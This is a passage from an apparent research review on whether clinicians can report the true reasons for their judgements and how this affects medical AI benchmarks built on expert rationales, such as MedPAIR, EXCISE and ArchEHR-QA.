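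Some of the gap may be statistical. With 130 cases, a regression can miss a weak influence, so a non-significant weight does not prove that a doctor ignored the cue. Still, any influence of family history was small. Its average weight was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for cholesterol, on a scale where 1 would mean that the cue decided everything.

The doctors were usually right when they said that a cue had no influence on the ratings, but a cue they called important might or might not have been. A benchmark's reference rationale may well therefore list findings that had no effect on the expert's decision, and a model could lose marks for leaving them out. It is harder to conclude that findings missing from a rationale had no effect. These doctors commented on every cue in a list, whereas an expert writing freely may omit a cue because it seems too obvious to mention or because, like the woman's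 pallor, it was never recorded in the notes.

Rheumatologists did no better. In *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis* (1986), Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues asked 89 British and Australian specialists how they assessed the severity of the disease. They then used the stated policies to predict the specialists' judgements of "paper patients", who were described only by their data. The stated policies accounted for 39% of the variance in those judgements. According to the 1990 review by Kirwan and colleagues, stated weights may predict no better than giving every cue the same weight. When the researchers tested both kinds of policy on new patients, the computed policies accounted for 88% of the variance and the stated ones for 34%, even though the doctors had described their policies after making all their judgements.

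Erratic judgement seems to explain only part of the mismatch between doctors' stated and actual policies, although nobody can accurately describe a policy that keeps changing. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV Rheumatologists' assessments of disease remain stable*, Kirwan and Currey had seven rheumatologists judge the same 50 paper patients twice, a year apart. The correlation between the two sets of judgements was 0.70, not far below the 0.76 for cases repeated on the same occasion. If the 0.76 roughly applies to the larger study, no fixed policy could account for much more than three-quarters of the variance there, but the stated policies accounted for only about half of that.

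### Agreement in words without agreement in decisions

Two doctors can agree about their reasons and still decide differently, although benchmark builders often treat agreement between experts as a sign that a reference rationale is sound. *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II. Judging 'current disease activity'* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues, 1983) studied two rheumatologists who shared a department and its patients. Three clinical variables accounted for more than 94% of the variance in their judgements, but the two doctors' policies differed markedly from each other and from what the doctors believed they were doing. They described their own practice in quite similar ways, yet one gave great weight to the patient's own overall assessment of the disease and the other ignored it.

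The 1990 review describes an even simpler case, in which two GPs diagnosed middle-ear infection from the appearance of the eardrum. In practice, one relied on whether the eardrum was red, while the other accepted red, pink or "injected" (with visibly swollen blood vessels). Their stated rules were more complicated but predicted each doctor's own diagnoses nearly as well as the computed rules did, so these doctors had fairly good insight when there were only a few cues. However, the small errors in their stated rules made the two doctors' rules look more alike. The doctors would agree on 80% of cases by their stated rules, compared with 58% by their computed rules.

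Exchanging stated reasons may not bring clinicians' judgements closer together. Kirwan and colleagues describe two clinicians who wanted to choose patients for a trial in the same way. The correlation between their judgements was 0.63, and after they discussed their decisions in detail for an hour, it was 0.64. They then saw graphs of their computed weights and talked for another hour, and the correlation rose to 0.76. This was only one pair, and practice may have helped a little.

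### Cues that nurses use and cues that predict harm

Even a perfect record of a clinician's actual reasons might be a poor standard for a model, because clinicians can rely on the wrong cues. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) asked 34 experienced nurses and 63 nursing students to judge whether 25 patients were at risk of sudden deterioration, first from written cases and then from a computerised mannequin with a bedside monitor. The cases came from real records, so the researchers knew which patients had gone on to intensive care, needed resuscitation or died, and could compare the weight each vital sign had in the judgements with its weight in predicting these outcomes.

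| Vital sign | Weight in predicting outcomes | Weight in judgements, written cases | Weight in judgements, mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 0.320 | 0.275 | 0.280 |
| Level of consciousness | 0.301 | 0.245 | 0.236 |
| Heart rate | 0.248 | 0.265 | no significant difference from outcomes |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| Temperature | 0.052 | 0.149 | 0.158 |

The figures are medians for nurses and students together, and individuals varied widely. As a group, they gave too little weight to breathing, consciousness and blood pressure, and gave temperature nearly three times the weight it should have had. Experienced nurses gave more weight than students to consciousness and blood pressure, both on paper and with the mannequin. They also gave breathing rate more weight with the mannequin than on paper, so weights measured with written vignettes may not hold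 at the bedside.

Yang and Thompson's study shows that matching clinicians and predicting harm are different goals. A triage model that copied the nurses' typical weights exactly would give too much weight to fever and too little to drowsiness. The outcome weights are also open to question, because admission to intensive care is partly a clinician's decision. The study does not test self-insight, because Yang and Thompson did not ask the nurses which signs they thought they had used.

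### Can people report why they decided?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known case against trusting people's accounts of their own reasons. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

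Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people look for a plausible cause, drawing on common beliefs about what influences such choices. Their explanation will be accurate when the real cause happens to be plausible. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson reported that outsiders who had only heard an experiment described often named the same causes as the participants.

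This fits much of what Evans and colleagues found. Every doctor learns that family history is a risk factor for heart disease, so a doctor would probably name it whether or not it had affected the decision. But this explanation does not fit what some GPs said about smoking, which also raises the risk. Nineteen said they were *less* likely to prescribe to smokers, and the ratings of 11 showed this. Some thought the drug was a waste when smoking was the bigger danger, and others wanted to withhold it until the patient gave up. Doctors who were only reciting risk factors would have said the opposite, so at least some of the GPs seem to have known something about their own policies.

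Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the main defence of verbal reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and a later book. They argued that people can usually report what they are attending to during a task if they say their thoughts aloud without stopping to explain them. Explaining is an extra task that can change how people think. They accepted that people cannot report what never reaches their attention.

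Studies of doctors have followed this advice. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, told family physicians to say whatever came to mind but not to explain their reasoning, and said only "keep talking" when they fell silent. They cite a large review that found no sign that thinking aloud changes performance, and a study in which family physicians were as accurate talking as silent. Skånér, Backlund and colleagues (2005), in *General practitioners' reasoning when considering the diagnosis heart failure*, add that thinking aloud often makes a task take longer. Unchanged accuracy suggests that talking does little harm, but Nurek and Kostopoulou acknowledge that doctors may not report automatic thoughts and may want to impress the researcher on the line.

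Thinking aloud gives information that cue weights or marked passages do not. Skånér and colleagues recorded 15 Swedish GPs as they worked through six patients with suspected heart failure. One patient had emphysema, a lung disease. One GP thought it could contribute to heart failure, while another saw it as an alternative explanation for the breathlessness. If both had only marked "emphysema" in the notes, their rationales would have matched, even though they used the finding to argue in opposite directions.

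A rationale written after a decision is weaker evidence of how the expert decided than either of these methods provides. Nisbett and Wilson's approach relies on experiments that change the possible causes of a decision, and Ericsson and Simon's relies on thoughts spoken during the task. Experts who write rationales for a benchmark use neither method. They explain their decisions afterwards, for a reader, and often already know the correct answer.

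### When the diagnosis shapes the reasons

A written rationale normally presents the findings first and the diagnosis as their result, but the diagnosis a clinician already favours can also influence how they interpret the findings. Psychologists call this *predecisional information distortion*, the tendency to interpret new evidence as favouring whichever option is already ahead.

Nurek and Kostopoulou studied this distortion in 50 British family physicians. One of their two cases was a breathless patient who might have heart failure or chronic lung disease. The case began with three findings that strongly favoured one diagnosis, and the favoured diagnosis varied at random between doctors. The next four findings were neutral, supporting both diagnoses equally. The researchers measured distortion by comparing the doctors' ratings of the neutral findings with those of earlier doctors who had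 no reason to prefer either diagnosis.

Half of the doctors rated each finding on a single 21-point scale between the two diagnoses. On average, they shifted neutral findings 1.24 points towards the diagnosis they already favoured. The other half rated the support for each diagnosis separately. Their ratings also shifted in the expected directions, though each shift fell just short of statistical significance. The bias also appeared in what this second group said aloud. They said a finding supported their favoured diagnosis 78% of the time when their rating was tilted towards it, and 50% of the time when it was not.

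Suppose one of these doctors writes that the patient has heart failure because of seven findings. The statement is not exactly false, since the four neutral findings may have made the doctor more confident. But the written list does not show that they did so partly because the doctor already suspected heart failure, or that a colleague who had started with the other three findings might cite the same four as evidence of lung disease.

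The form of the question also changed what the doctors said. Doctors who used a single scale spoke against the less favoured diagnosis for 7% of findings, compared with 26% for those who had to rate each diagnosis separately. A benchmark that asks experts for evidence against every wrong option may likewise collect objections they would not otherwise have thought of.

The diagnosis a radiologist expects can affect even what they report seeing. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave radiologists chest X-rays of young children, some of whom had bronchiolitis, a viral infection of the small airways. The researchers invented medical histories for the difficult films, pairing the same film sometimes with a history that suggested bronchiolitis and sometimes with a normal one. The history changed how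 the radiologists rated both the diagnosis and the presence of particular signs on the film.

This isn't necessarily bad practice, because context helps a radiologist tell an enlarged heart from a normal one that looks enlarged on an X-ray because the patient was turned slightly to one side. But Norman and colleagues conclude that the reported signs are not independent evidence for the diagnosis. A reference rationale that reads "thickened airway walls, therefore bronchiolitis" may list a sign that the radiologist would not have reported if given a different history.

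### Recognition and analysis

Dual-process accounts of diagnosis distinguish two kinds of reasoning. In *non-analytic* reasoning, or System 1, the clinician quickly recognises a pattern from earlier patients, without much conscious effort. In *analytic* reasoning, or System 2, the clinician deliberately compares the possible diagnoses with the findings.

Durning, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Dual processing theory and experts' reasoning*, studied both using the kind of question found in medical benchmarks. Twenty-two specialists in internal medicine answered 32 questions from American licensing and certification exams. They had up to a minute to read each vignette and seven seconds to choose an answer. They described their thinking only after answering, because the researchers did not want talking to interfere with quick recognition. Coders then classified each description.

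Recognition accounted for 56% of the correct answers and 33% of the wrong ones. Analysis accounted for 7% of the correct answers and 16% of the wrong ones, and most of the rest were mixtures or guesses. Doctors probably had to analyse the cases they did not recognise, and seven seconds is a short time to compare five options, so these figures don't show that analysis makes doctors less accurate.

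The coding also depended on how the doctors talked. The coders counted a statement like "the patient has X, Y and Z, so this is the diagnosis" as recognition. But a doctor could summarise the case this way after ruling out the alternatives, or could recognise the diagnosis instantly and add a comparison afterwards.

Written rationales suit deliberate reasoning better than pattern recognition. Clinicians who compare diagnoses deliberately can report intermediate steps, such as a finding that ruled out one option. Those who recognise a pattern can list findings that fit it, but they may not know which findings prompted the recognition, and their rationale will not include the earlier patients from whom they learned the pattern. A reference rationale that eliminates the options one by one may therefore describe a sound method that few experts use to answer the question.

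In *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors* (Surry, Torre and colleagues, 2018), fourteen students, residents and senior doctors each answered 15 exam questions and described their thinking after every five. Some of their reasons would not appear in any answer key. One participant rejected a type of dementia partly because it had been the answer to an earlier question. Another noticed that a patient was taking the drug pentamidine only while describing the case, when it was too late to change the answer. The recording captured this participant's surprise, whereas a polished written rationale would probably have mentioned the drug as though it had been part of the decision.

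The researchers coded the transcripts for signs of bias, gaps in knowledge and other weaknesses. They found at least one in each of the 64 wrong answers and in 98 of the 146 correct ones. Each additional type of cognitive bias raised the odds of a wrong answer by about 70%. The 98 correct answers with weaknesses are the cases in which a clean expert rationale is most likely to differ from what the person was thinking.

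### How far to trust the computed weights

All the evidence that doctors misdescribe their policies depends on the computed weights being a better guide to how they decide than their own accounts, and there are good reasons to question this. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, wrote that a complex process peculiar to each clinician lies between the information and the judgement. "Paramorphic" means that an equation can reproduce a judge's decisions without reproducing the thinking behind them. The nurse in the worked example may not have added up any points, because the rule "high if pale, otherwise low" would produce nearly the same ratings.

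Clinicians may also combine cues, so that one finding matters only when another is present. In the 1960s, Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer found that radiologists often did this when judging whether stomach ulcers were cancerous. A simple equation leaves out such combinations, though a doctor might describe them correctly. The equations still usually predict judgements well, and they don't have to describe a doctor's thoughts to be useful for checking a rationale. If researchers vary a cue independently of the others and the ratings hardly change, the cue had little overall influence on those ratings.

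That argument fails when cues vary together. If pallor and low blood pressure always occurred together in the nurse's vignettes, only their combined effect of 46 points would be visible, not the separate effects of 40 and 6. A regression could assign all 46 points to pallor, all to blood pressure, or any split between them, and its predictions would be the same.

The nurses' apparent reliance on temperature may be partly due to correlations between the vital signs. Yang and Thompson based each weight on the simple correlation between a vital sign and the judgements, and their cases came from real patients, in whom fever and a fast heart rate often occur together. A nurse who looked only at heart rate could therefore seem to be using temperature. In the written cases, heart rate, breathing rate and consciousness predicted the judgements just as well without temperature and blood pressure as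 with them.

Evans and colleagues avoided the problem by generating cue values at random, so that no two cues correlated above 0.20. But this produces some unusual patients. They also left out the separate measurements of "good" and "bad" cholesterol that a GP would normally check, because these are closely related to total cholesterol. Studies comparing doctors' judgements of paper and real patients have given mixed but mostly reassuring results. In a rheumatology study that Kirwan and colleagues describe, doctors' judgements of real patients typically correlated at 0.9 with their judgements of the same data on paper some weeks later. Agreement was lower for ear infections, which doctors diagnose largely by looking.

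The number of vignettes is another constraint. Eight yes-or-no cues have 256 possible combinations, which is more than a busy doctor will judge. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* (Brehaut, Poses and colleagues, 2007) describes a plan to vary eight cues across only 16 vignettes. A design like this can estimate the separate effect of each cue, but it can't distinguish many of the ways two cues might work together.

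Finally, scoring a cue out of 10 is an odd task, and doctors who do it badly may still know their own policies in some other form. For example, they might recognise a policy they could not have described. There is little evidence on this for clinicians. Kirwan and colleagues mention an unpublished study in which GPs rated computed models of their judgements as "credible", although some dismissed the whole method as artificial. This is a weak test, since a doctor might also find a colleague's model credible. A harder test would mix each doctor's computed policy with those of several colleagues and ask the doctor to identify their own.

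## Do models rely on the passages that clinicians mark?

Judgement analysis is easier on a model than on a doctor. Researchers can run a model on the same case hundreds of times with different sentences missing, whereas a doctor would get tired and remember earlier answers. Researchers can therefore check whether the sentences people mark as important are the ones that influence the model's answer.

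In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) compared which sentences models and medical trainees favoured in multiple-choice medical questions. The choices often differed, and models usually answered better after the sentences that trainees thought unimportant were removed. Both findings depend heavily on how the trainees produced their labels.

### How MedPAIR compares trainees with models

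Thirty-six physician trainees labelled 1,300 questions. Most of the trainees were medical students in the later years of training, and 72% had passed the first part of the American licensing exam. The questions came from four sources: 193 from the medical part of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark; 582 from the JAMA Clinical Challenge, a medical journal's collection of difficult real cases; 207 from MedBullets, which has practice questions for the licensing exam; and 318 from MedXpertQA, a set of very hard questions with up to ten options.

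The trainees chose an answer and then gave each sentence of the case one of three labels:

- *High relevance* means that the sentence gives specific and essential information, and that the answer would be significantly affected if it were missing or altered.
- *Low relevance* means that the sentence gives background that may help but does not directly answer the question.
- *Irrelevant* means that removing the sentence would not affect anyone's answer.

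The first and last definitions are predictions about what would happen without the sentence. The trainees did not test these predictions. Similarly, the Plymouth GPs rated the importance of cues that turned out to have little effect on their prescribing.

For three open models (Qwen-14B, Qwen-72B and Llama-70B), Hao and colleagues estimated the influence of each sentence with a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in *ContextCite* (2024). ContextCite resembles judgement analysis, with sentences as the cues:

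1. Record the model's answer to the full case.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences, and record the probability p that the model now gives to its original answer. Repeat this many times.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear equation better.
4. Fit an equation that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to zero. The remaining weights are the sentences' scores.

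Removing many combinations helps when evidence is redundant. Suppose a triage note has one sentence about a fast pulse and another about low blood pressure, and either is enough for the model to output "emergency". The log-odds are 2 if at least one sentence is present and −2 if both are missing. Removing one sentence at a time changes nothing, so each seems unimportant. Across all four combinations, the log-odds average 2 when the pulse sentence is present and 0 when it is missing, so it gets a weight of 2 before any LASSO adjustment, as does the blood pressure sentence. The equation is still only an approximation. It predicts log-odds of 3 for the full note instead of the true 2, because it adds both weights even though either sentence alone has the full effect.

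In tests on news articles and Wikipedia pages, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite predicted the effect of removing sentences better than attention weights did, even with 32 random removals. They did not test it on patient cases, and Hao and colleagues warn that its scores do not always reflect how relevant a sentence was to a medical answer.

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so Hao and colleagues prompted it to label the sentences itself, using the instructions given to the trainees. Its agreement with the trainees therefore shows how closely its stated reasons match theirs. For the open models, agreement shows how closely an estimate of what influenced the model matches the trainees' stated reasons.

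One of the paper's examples describes a woman with back pain. The correct diagnosis, out of ten options, is right-on-right sacral torsion, a twist of the bone at the base of the spine.

| Sentence in the case (shortened) | Trainees | GPT-4o's own labels | Llama-70B, ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 29-year-old woman has had low back pain for five days | High | High | High |
| Her new job involves walking several miles a day | Low | Low | High |
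| The pain does not spread, and she has had no injury | Low | High | High |
| She takes only an oral contraceptive | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Low |

Hao and colleagues suggest that Llama-70B may have given too much weight to the walking. But as printed, none of the four sentences states which way the bone has twisted, so a reader couldn't identify the right option even from the one that everybody rated highly. The labels seem to show what readers would expect to matter in a case of back pain, rather than what settles this question.

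### Agreement that chance could produce

Overall concordance, the overlap between the sentences a model chose as relevant and those the trainees chose, ranged from 44.9% to 65.9%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance.

Suppose a case has n sentences and the trainees mark k of them. If someone picks k sentences at random, each pick has a k/n chance of being a marked sentence, so the expected share of matches is also k/n. In a case of 12 sentences, this is 25% if the trainees mark three, 50% if they mark six and 67% if they mark eight. The last figure is higher than the best overall concordance in MedPAIR.

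A simple correction shows how much of the possible improvement over chance a model achieves:

agreement above chance = (observed share − k/n) / (1 − k/n)

If trainees typically mark a quarter of the sentences, correcting for chance changes a concordance of 65.9% to 0.55 and one of 44.9% to 0.27. If they mark half, the corrected figures are 0.32 and −0.10, so the lower one is worse than guessing. Since k and n vary between questions, an evaluator should calculate the baseline for each question before averaging.

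Random selection is also a weak baseline. Trainees, GPT-4o and ContextCite all gave their highest ratings to sentences at the start of a case, which usually contain the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A rule that always chose the opening sentences might match the trainees fairly well without using any medical knowledge. It would also be useful to compare the trainees' labels with each other, because a model can hardly be expected to match people more closely than they match each other. In a survey after the study, 59% of the trainees who replied described the labelling as moderately ambiguous.

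Even a score only slightly above a proper baseline would not necessarily indicate a fault in the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish *contributive* attribution, which identifies what caused a model to produce a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which identifies what supports the statement. ContextCite is contributive, and the trainees' labels are corroborative. When a model gets a question wrong, ContextCite should find the sentences that led it to the wrong option. These ought to differ from the sentences that support the right option, so good agreement with the trainees' labels would be harder to explain than disagreement.

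### Labels given with an answer in mind

The trainees labelled sentences after choosing an answer, and Hao and colleagues kept only the labels from the 2,918 of 6,224 responses that were correct. These labels may therefore reflect which sentences support the right answer rather than which ones someone would need while still deciding. Norman and colleagues found a similar effect in radiologists, whose reports of what was on an X-ray changed with the diagnosis they had reason to expect.

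The instructions probably strengthened the effect. Trainees were told to give low relevance to findings that could rule out the diagnosis and to a negative history that contradicts it, such as no earlier nosebleeds in a patient whose diagnosis is a nosebleed. For questions about treatment, they were also told to give low relevance to findings that rule out other conditions needing different treatment. A filter that removes low-relevance sentences will therefore tend to remove evidence against the correct answer and evidence that rules out the alternatives.

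In the Cancun vignette, for example, the absence of a rash or lesions counts against syphilis but does not directly point to chlamydia. So a trainee following the instructions might well give it low relevance, even though a doctor comparing the four options would want to know it.

Hao and colleagues' method of combining the labels also produced some odd results. They scored high relevance as 1, low as 0.5 and irrelevant as 0, then averaged the scores of the one to three trainees whose labels they had kept. An average above 0.66 counted as high and one below 0.33 as irrelevant. A sentence that one trainee rated high and two rated low averages 0.667, so it counts as highly relevant although most of the trainees disagreed. A sentence with two low ratings and one irrelevant rating averages 0.333, just above the lower limit. The paper nevertheless lists this combination as irrelevant, even though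 two of the three trainees thought the sentence had some relevance.

### What happens when the sentences are removed

Hao and colleagues then removed every sentence with a low-relevance or irrelevant label and ran the models again. They call the share of answers that this spoiled the *spurious rate*:

spurious rate = questions right on the full case but wrong on the shortened case / all questions

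The denominator seems to be all the questions in a dataset, not just those the model first got right. For instance, Llama-70B's 1.6% on MMLU matches 3 out of 193 questions, but no whole number divided by its roughly 150 correct answers gives 1.6%.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Qwen-72B | Llama-70B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.8% |
| JAMA | 6.5% | 8.6% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
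| MedBullets | 4.8% | 5.8% | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 4.1% | 4.1% | 6.0% | 8.8% |

Dividing by all questions makes the rate look low on hard questions, because a model that gets few questions right has few correct answers to lose. GPT-4o's rate is 4.1% on MedXpertQA and 6.5% on JAMA, but it initially answered only 16.4% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for JAMA. It lost 25% of its correct answers on MedXpertQA and about 9% on JAMA.

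Calling a changed answer "spurious" also assumes that the model had no good reason to use the missing sentences. If a model chose chlamydia partly because the absence of lesions made syphilis less likely, and switched to syphilis when that sentence was removed, the change would count as spurious. Some answers may also change because a model's output varies from run to run or because the shortened case reads oddly. The rate measures how often a correct answer depended on text that the trainees valued little, but not how often the model was wrong to use that text.

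Removing sentences corrected more answers than it made wrong. The next table shows the change in GPT-4o's accuracy, in percentage points, when different people or models chose which sentences to remove.

| Labels used to remove sentences | MMLU | JAMA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | +0.8 | +10.2 | +9.6 | +24.8 |
| GPT-4o itself | +1.8 | +10.4 | +8.6 | +8.8 |
| Qwen-72B, ContextCite | −1.8 | +4.0 | +2.3 | +24.6 |
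| Llama-70B, ContextCite | −2.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +22.4 |

The paper's text describes GPT-4o's own labels as the least reliable and says they sometimes lowered accuracy, but in the paper's table they raised accuracy on all four datasets. They did slightly better than the trainees' labels on two datasets and one point worse on a third. The trainees' labels were much better only on MedXpertQA.

The paper's overall figures overstate the benefit of the trainees' labels. They show GPT-4o's accuracy rising by almost 34 points, from 39.3% to 73.0%, although no single dataset gained more than 25. Weighting the four datasets by number of questions gives the same 73.0% but a starting accuracy of about 61%, so the real gain is about 12 points.

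A difference of twelve points is still large, and it has at least three possible explanations. The removed sentences may have distracted the model, as Hao and colleagues believe. Shorter cases may be easier regardless of which sentences are removed. Or the remaining sentences may hint at the answer, because the people who chose them knew it. Removing the same number of sentences at random would test the second explanation, but none of the conditions did this.

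The results for MedXpertQA make the control especially important. Choosing sentences by Llama-70B's ContextCite scores barely helped on JAMA or MedBullets, yet on MedXpertQA it helped almost as much as using the trainees' labels. Such different ways of choosing sentences all add 22 to 25 points there, so the gain may depend mostly on something other than which sentences are chosen. The starting score was also unusually low. *MedXpertQA* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that GPT-4o scored 30.4% on all 2,450 text questions when it wrote out a chain of thought. The 16.4% in MedPAIR comes from a smaller sample and a prompt that asked only for the answer, so a better prompt might have produced some of the gain by itself.

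The trainees' scores fit the third explanation. Their accuracy on MedXpertQA rose from 23.5% on full cases to 59.5% on shortened ones, and distraction alone seems unlikely to have lowered medical students' accuracy by 36 points. However, the second round used only 93 of the 318 questions, so the two scores do not cover the same set.

The *MedPAIR* website now describes a stricter version of the comparison, with 933 questions. Every condition has the same denominator, unanswered questions count as wrong, and a paired statistical test checks whether each improvement could be due to chance. These changes address some of the statistical problems, but not the hindsight in the labels. The description also doesn't mention random removal.

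Choosing evidence first does not always improve answers. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs related to Clinical Course* tested models on questions about hospital stays, using clinical notes in which annotators had marked the essential sentences. Models that had to select their evidence before answering did worse on most measures than models that answered first or did both together. Unlike in MedPAIR, the answers were free text and the models chose the evidence themselves, but the result suggests that a poor selection can remove something useful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, however, improved answers to general-knowledge questions by keeping only the highest-scoring sentences. Their texts included much material unrelated to the question, whereas exam writers usually include details deliberately, even if only to mislead.

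### Sentences that are irrelevant by design

Researchers can add a sentence that is certainly irrelevant instead of asking people which existing sentences are. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) did this with MedQA questions in *EXCISE*. Each added sentence pointed to one of the wrong options, either by mentioning a medical detail about someone other than the patient or by using a medical term as a joke or metaphor. In one case, the patient's aunt remarked that her parrot had teardrop-shaped feathers. With that sentence added, Llama-3.1-8B chose "teardrop cells" instead of the correct answer, "smudge cells".

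Nine open models, including some built for medicine and some designed to reason at length, lost between 19 and 32 percentage points. A separate model wrote eight candidate sentences for each wrong option, and Hong and colleagues kept the one that misled that model most. This makes it a stress test, so the losses don't estimate how often such errors happen in practice. With distractors from an earlier benchmark, the same models lost 7 to 13 points. Two doctoral students in epidemiology checked 100 of the new questions, and neither thought any added sentence changed the correct answer.

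Hong and colleagues then tried two ways to cancel the effect of the added sentence. One switched off a fixed set of attention heads (the parts of the model that pass information between words) that earlier research had linked to distraction. The other left all the heads on but stopped the model from using the added sentence. They also tested added sentences that pointed to the *correct* option. The table gives average accuracy for four models, which scored about 65% on the original questions.

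| Intervention | Added sentence points to a wrong option | Added sentence points to the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| Switching off attention heads | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Blocking the added sentence | 64.4% | 65.0% |

Blocking the distracting sentence brings accuracy back to about 65% in both cases, as if the sentence were not there. Switching off the heads instead makes the model avoid whichever option the sentence points to. The second column is needed to see this difference, because in the first column both interventions seem to make the model ignore the sentence.

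MedPAIR would benefit from a similar check, because higher accuracy after removing sentences doesn't show why the removal helped. Hao and colleagues excluded the labels from more than 3,000 wrong responses, which could be used to test this. If removing sentences according to a trainee's labels moves models towards that trainee's wrong answer, the labels are conveying the answer. If accuracy rises even with these labels, the better explanation is that the removed sentences were distracting the models.

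The EXCISE experiments also show that asking a model what is relevant may not reveal what it uses. With the parrot in the text, Llama-3.1-8B's chain of thought called it a red herring and then treated it as a clue. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information changed accuracy by half a point or less in all three models tested. Having them list irrelevant details before reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 5.5 points compared with ordinary chain of thought. Rewriting the case to leave out irrelevant material raised accuracy by 2.8 to 15 points. This may be why GPT-4o's own labels were useful in MedPAIR, where the sentences it rated as unimportant were removed from the text.

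The results are more reassuring for unaltered questions. Hong and colleagues used the similarity of the model's internal representations to measure how well each sentence fitted the rest of the case. The most influential sentence was also the worst-fitting one in only 12–13% of unaltered questions, slightly less than the 15% expected by chance. When an added distractor turned a right answer wrong, it was the worst-fitting sentence in 78–93% of cases. So models that are easy to mislead may still rely mostly on connected clinical facts when questions are unaltered. But this measure of fit comes from the model itself, and a sentence can fit a case well without being a good reason for the answer.

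The models in these experiments were fairly small, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer and larger models may be harder to distract, but neither study shows whether they are.

### Finding the evidence after the answer

Some newer benchmarks score the selection of evidence directly. In ArchEHR-QA 2026, a competition based on real hospital records, one task is to find the smallest set of sentences in a clinical note that supports an answer to a patient's question. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), which describes one team's entry, reports that the organisers score this task with F1. F1 combines precision, the share of selected sentences that the annotators marked, with recall, the share of marked sentences that the system selected. If the annotators marked k of a note's n sentences and a system picks k at random, precision and recall both average k/n, so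 F1 needs the same baseline as concordance.

A high F1 would mean that a system can find the sentences clinicians regard as support, which is useful for a patient who wants to check an answer against the notes, but not that the answer came from those sentences. Another team's paper, *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), describes a predict-then-explain design called "answer-first evidence grounding". The system selects sentences after it has produced the answer, so the selected sentences cannot have influenced the answer.

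### Training on marked passages

Marked passages can also serve as training data. If they contain what a model needs, a model trained only on them should do nearly as well as one trained on whole documents. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text*, Metzner and colleagues tested this on cancer pathology reports. For each report, the model had to identify which of 69 sites in the body the cancer began in. This is document classification rather than question answering, because the question and the list of answers are the same for every report.

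Specialists had marked 99,125 rationales in these reports while checking the output of an automatic coding system. The average rationale was about 14 words long and covered roughly 4% of its report. Metzner and colleagues trained two versions of a language model on the rationales alone, on the reports with the rationales removed, or on the complete reports. They tested every model on complete reports. The table shows accuracy and macro F1, which averages the scores for the 69 sites, giving rare cancers the same weight as common ones.

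| Training text | Basic model: accuracy | Basic model: macro F1 | Extended model: accuracy | Extended model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales only | 0.801 | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.426 |
| Reports without rationales | 0.881 | 0.553 | 0.900 | 0.579 |
| Complete reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |

Models trained only on the specialists' rationales did worst, while removing the rationales from the training reports made little difference, except for a small loss on rarer cancers. Part of the gap is probably due to the design, because the rationale-only models were trained on fragments and then had to classify reports about 40 times as long, which is the out-of-distribution problem in reverse. Testing them on rationales as well would have separated the effect of missing information from the effect of training only on short texts.

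The strong results from models trained without rationales do not show that the marked passages are unimportant either. A pathology report may mention the affected organ several times, so a model can learn from an unmarked sentence what it would have learned from the marked one. When it then classifies a complete report, it may well use the marked passage too. On the test reports, models trained without rationales gave high attention weights to the marked words about as often as models trained on complete reports did, although attention weights do not reliably show how much a word influences the classification.

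Metzner and colleagues also used rationales as extra training examples alongside the complete reports. In the basic model, adding 96,679 rationales raised accuracy from 0.885 to 0.888, while adding the same number of new reports raised it to 0.903. They then kept only rationales with high sufficiency, measured with Carton and colleagues' bounded formula. If sufficiency identifies good rationales, this filtering should have improved accuracy, and stricter filtering should have improved it more.

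Filtering rationales by sufficiency had inconsistent effects on the models' performance. The basic model's macro F1 rose from 0.571 to 0.586 with a sufficiency threshold of 0.2 and to 0.580 with a threshold of 0.817. The extended model's macro F1 rose from 0.617 to 0.620 with the lower threshold but fell to 0.610 with the higher one. Results for individual cancers varied more. When the researchers added 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancers, the stricter filter raised the basic model's F1 for kidney cancer from 0.432 to 0.539 but lowered it for thyroid cancer from 0.089 to 0.044.

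Sufficiency also tended to be higher for cancers with more training reports. Metzner and colleagues think the more likely reason is that the model is more confident about common cancers, and doubt that specialists mark better passages for them. If so, a filter based on sufficiency would favour passages about common cancers rather than well-chosen ones.

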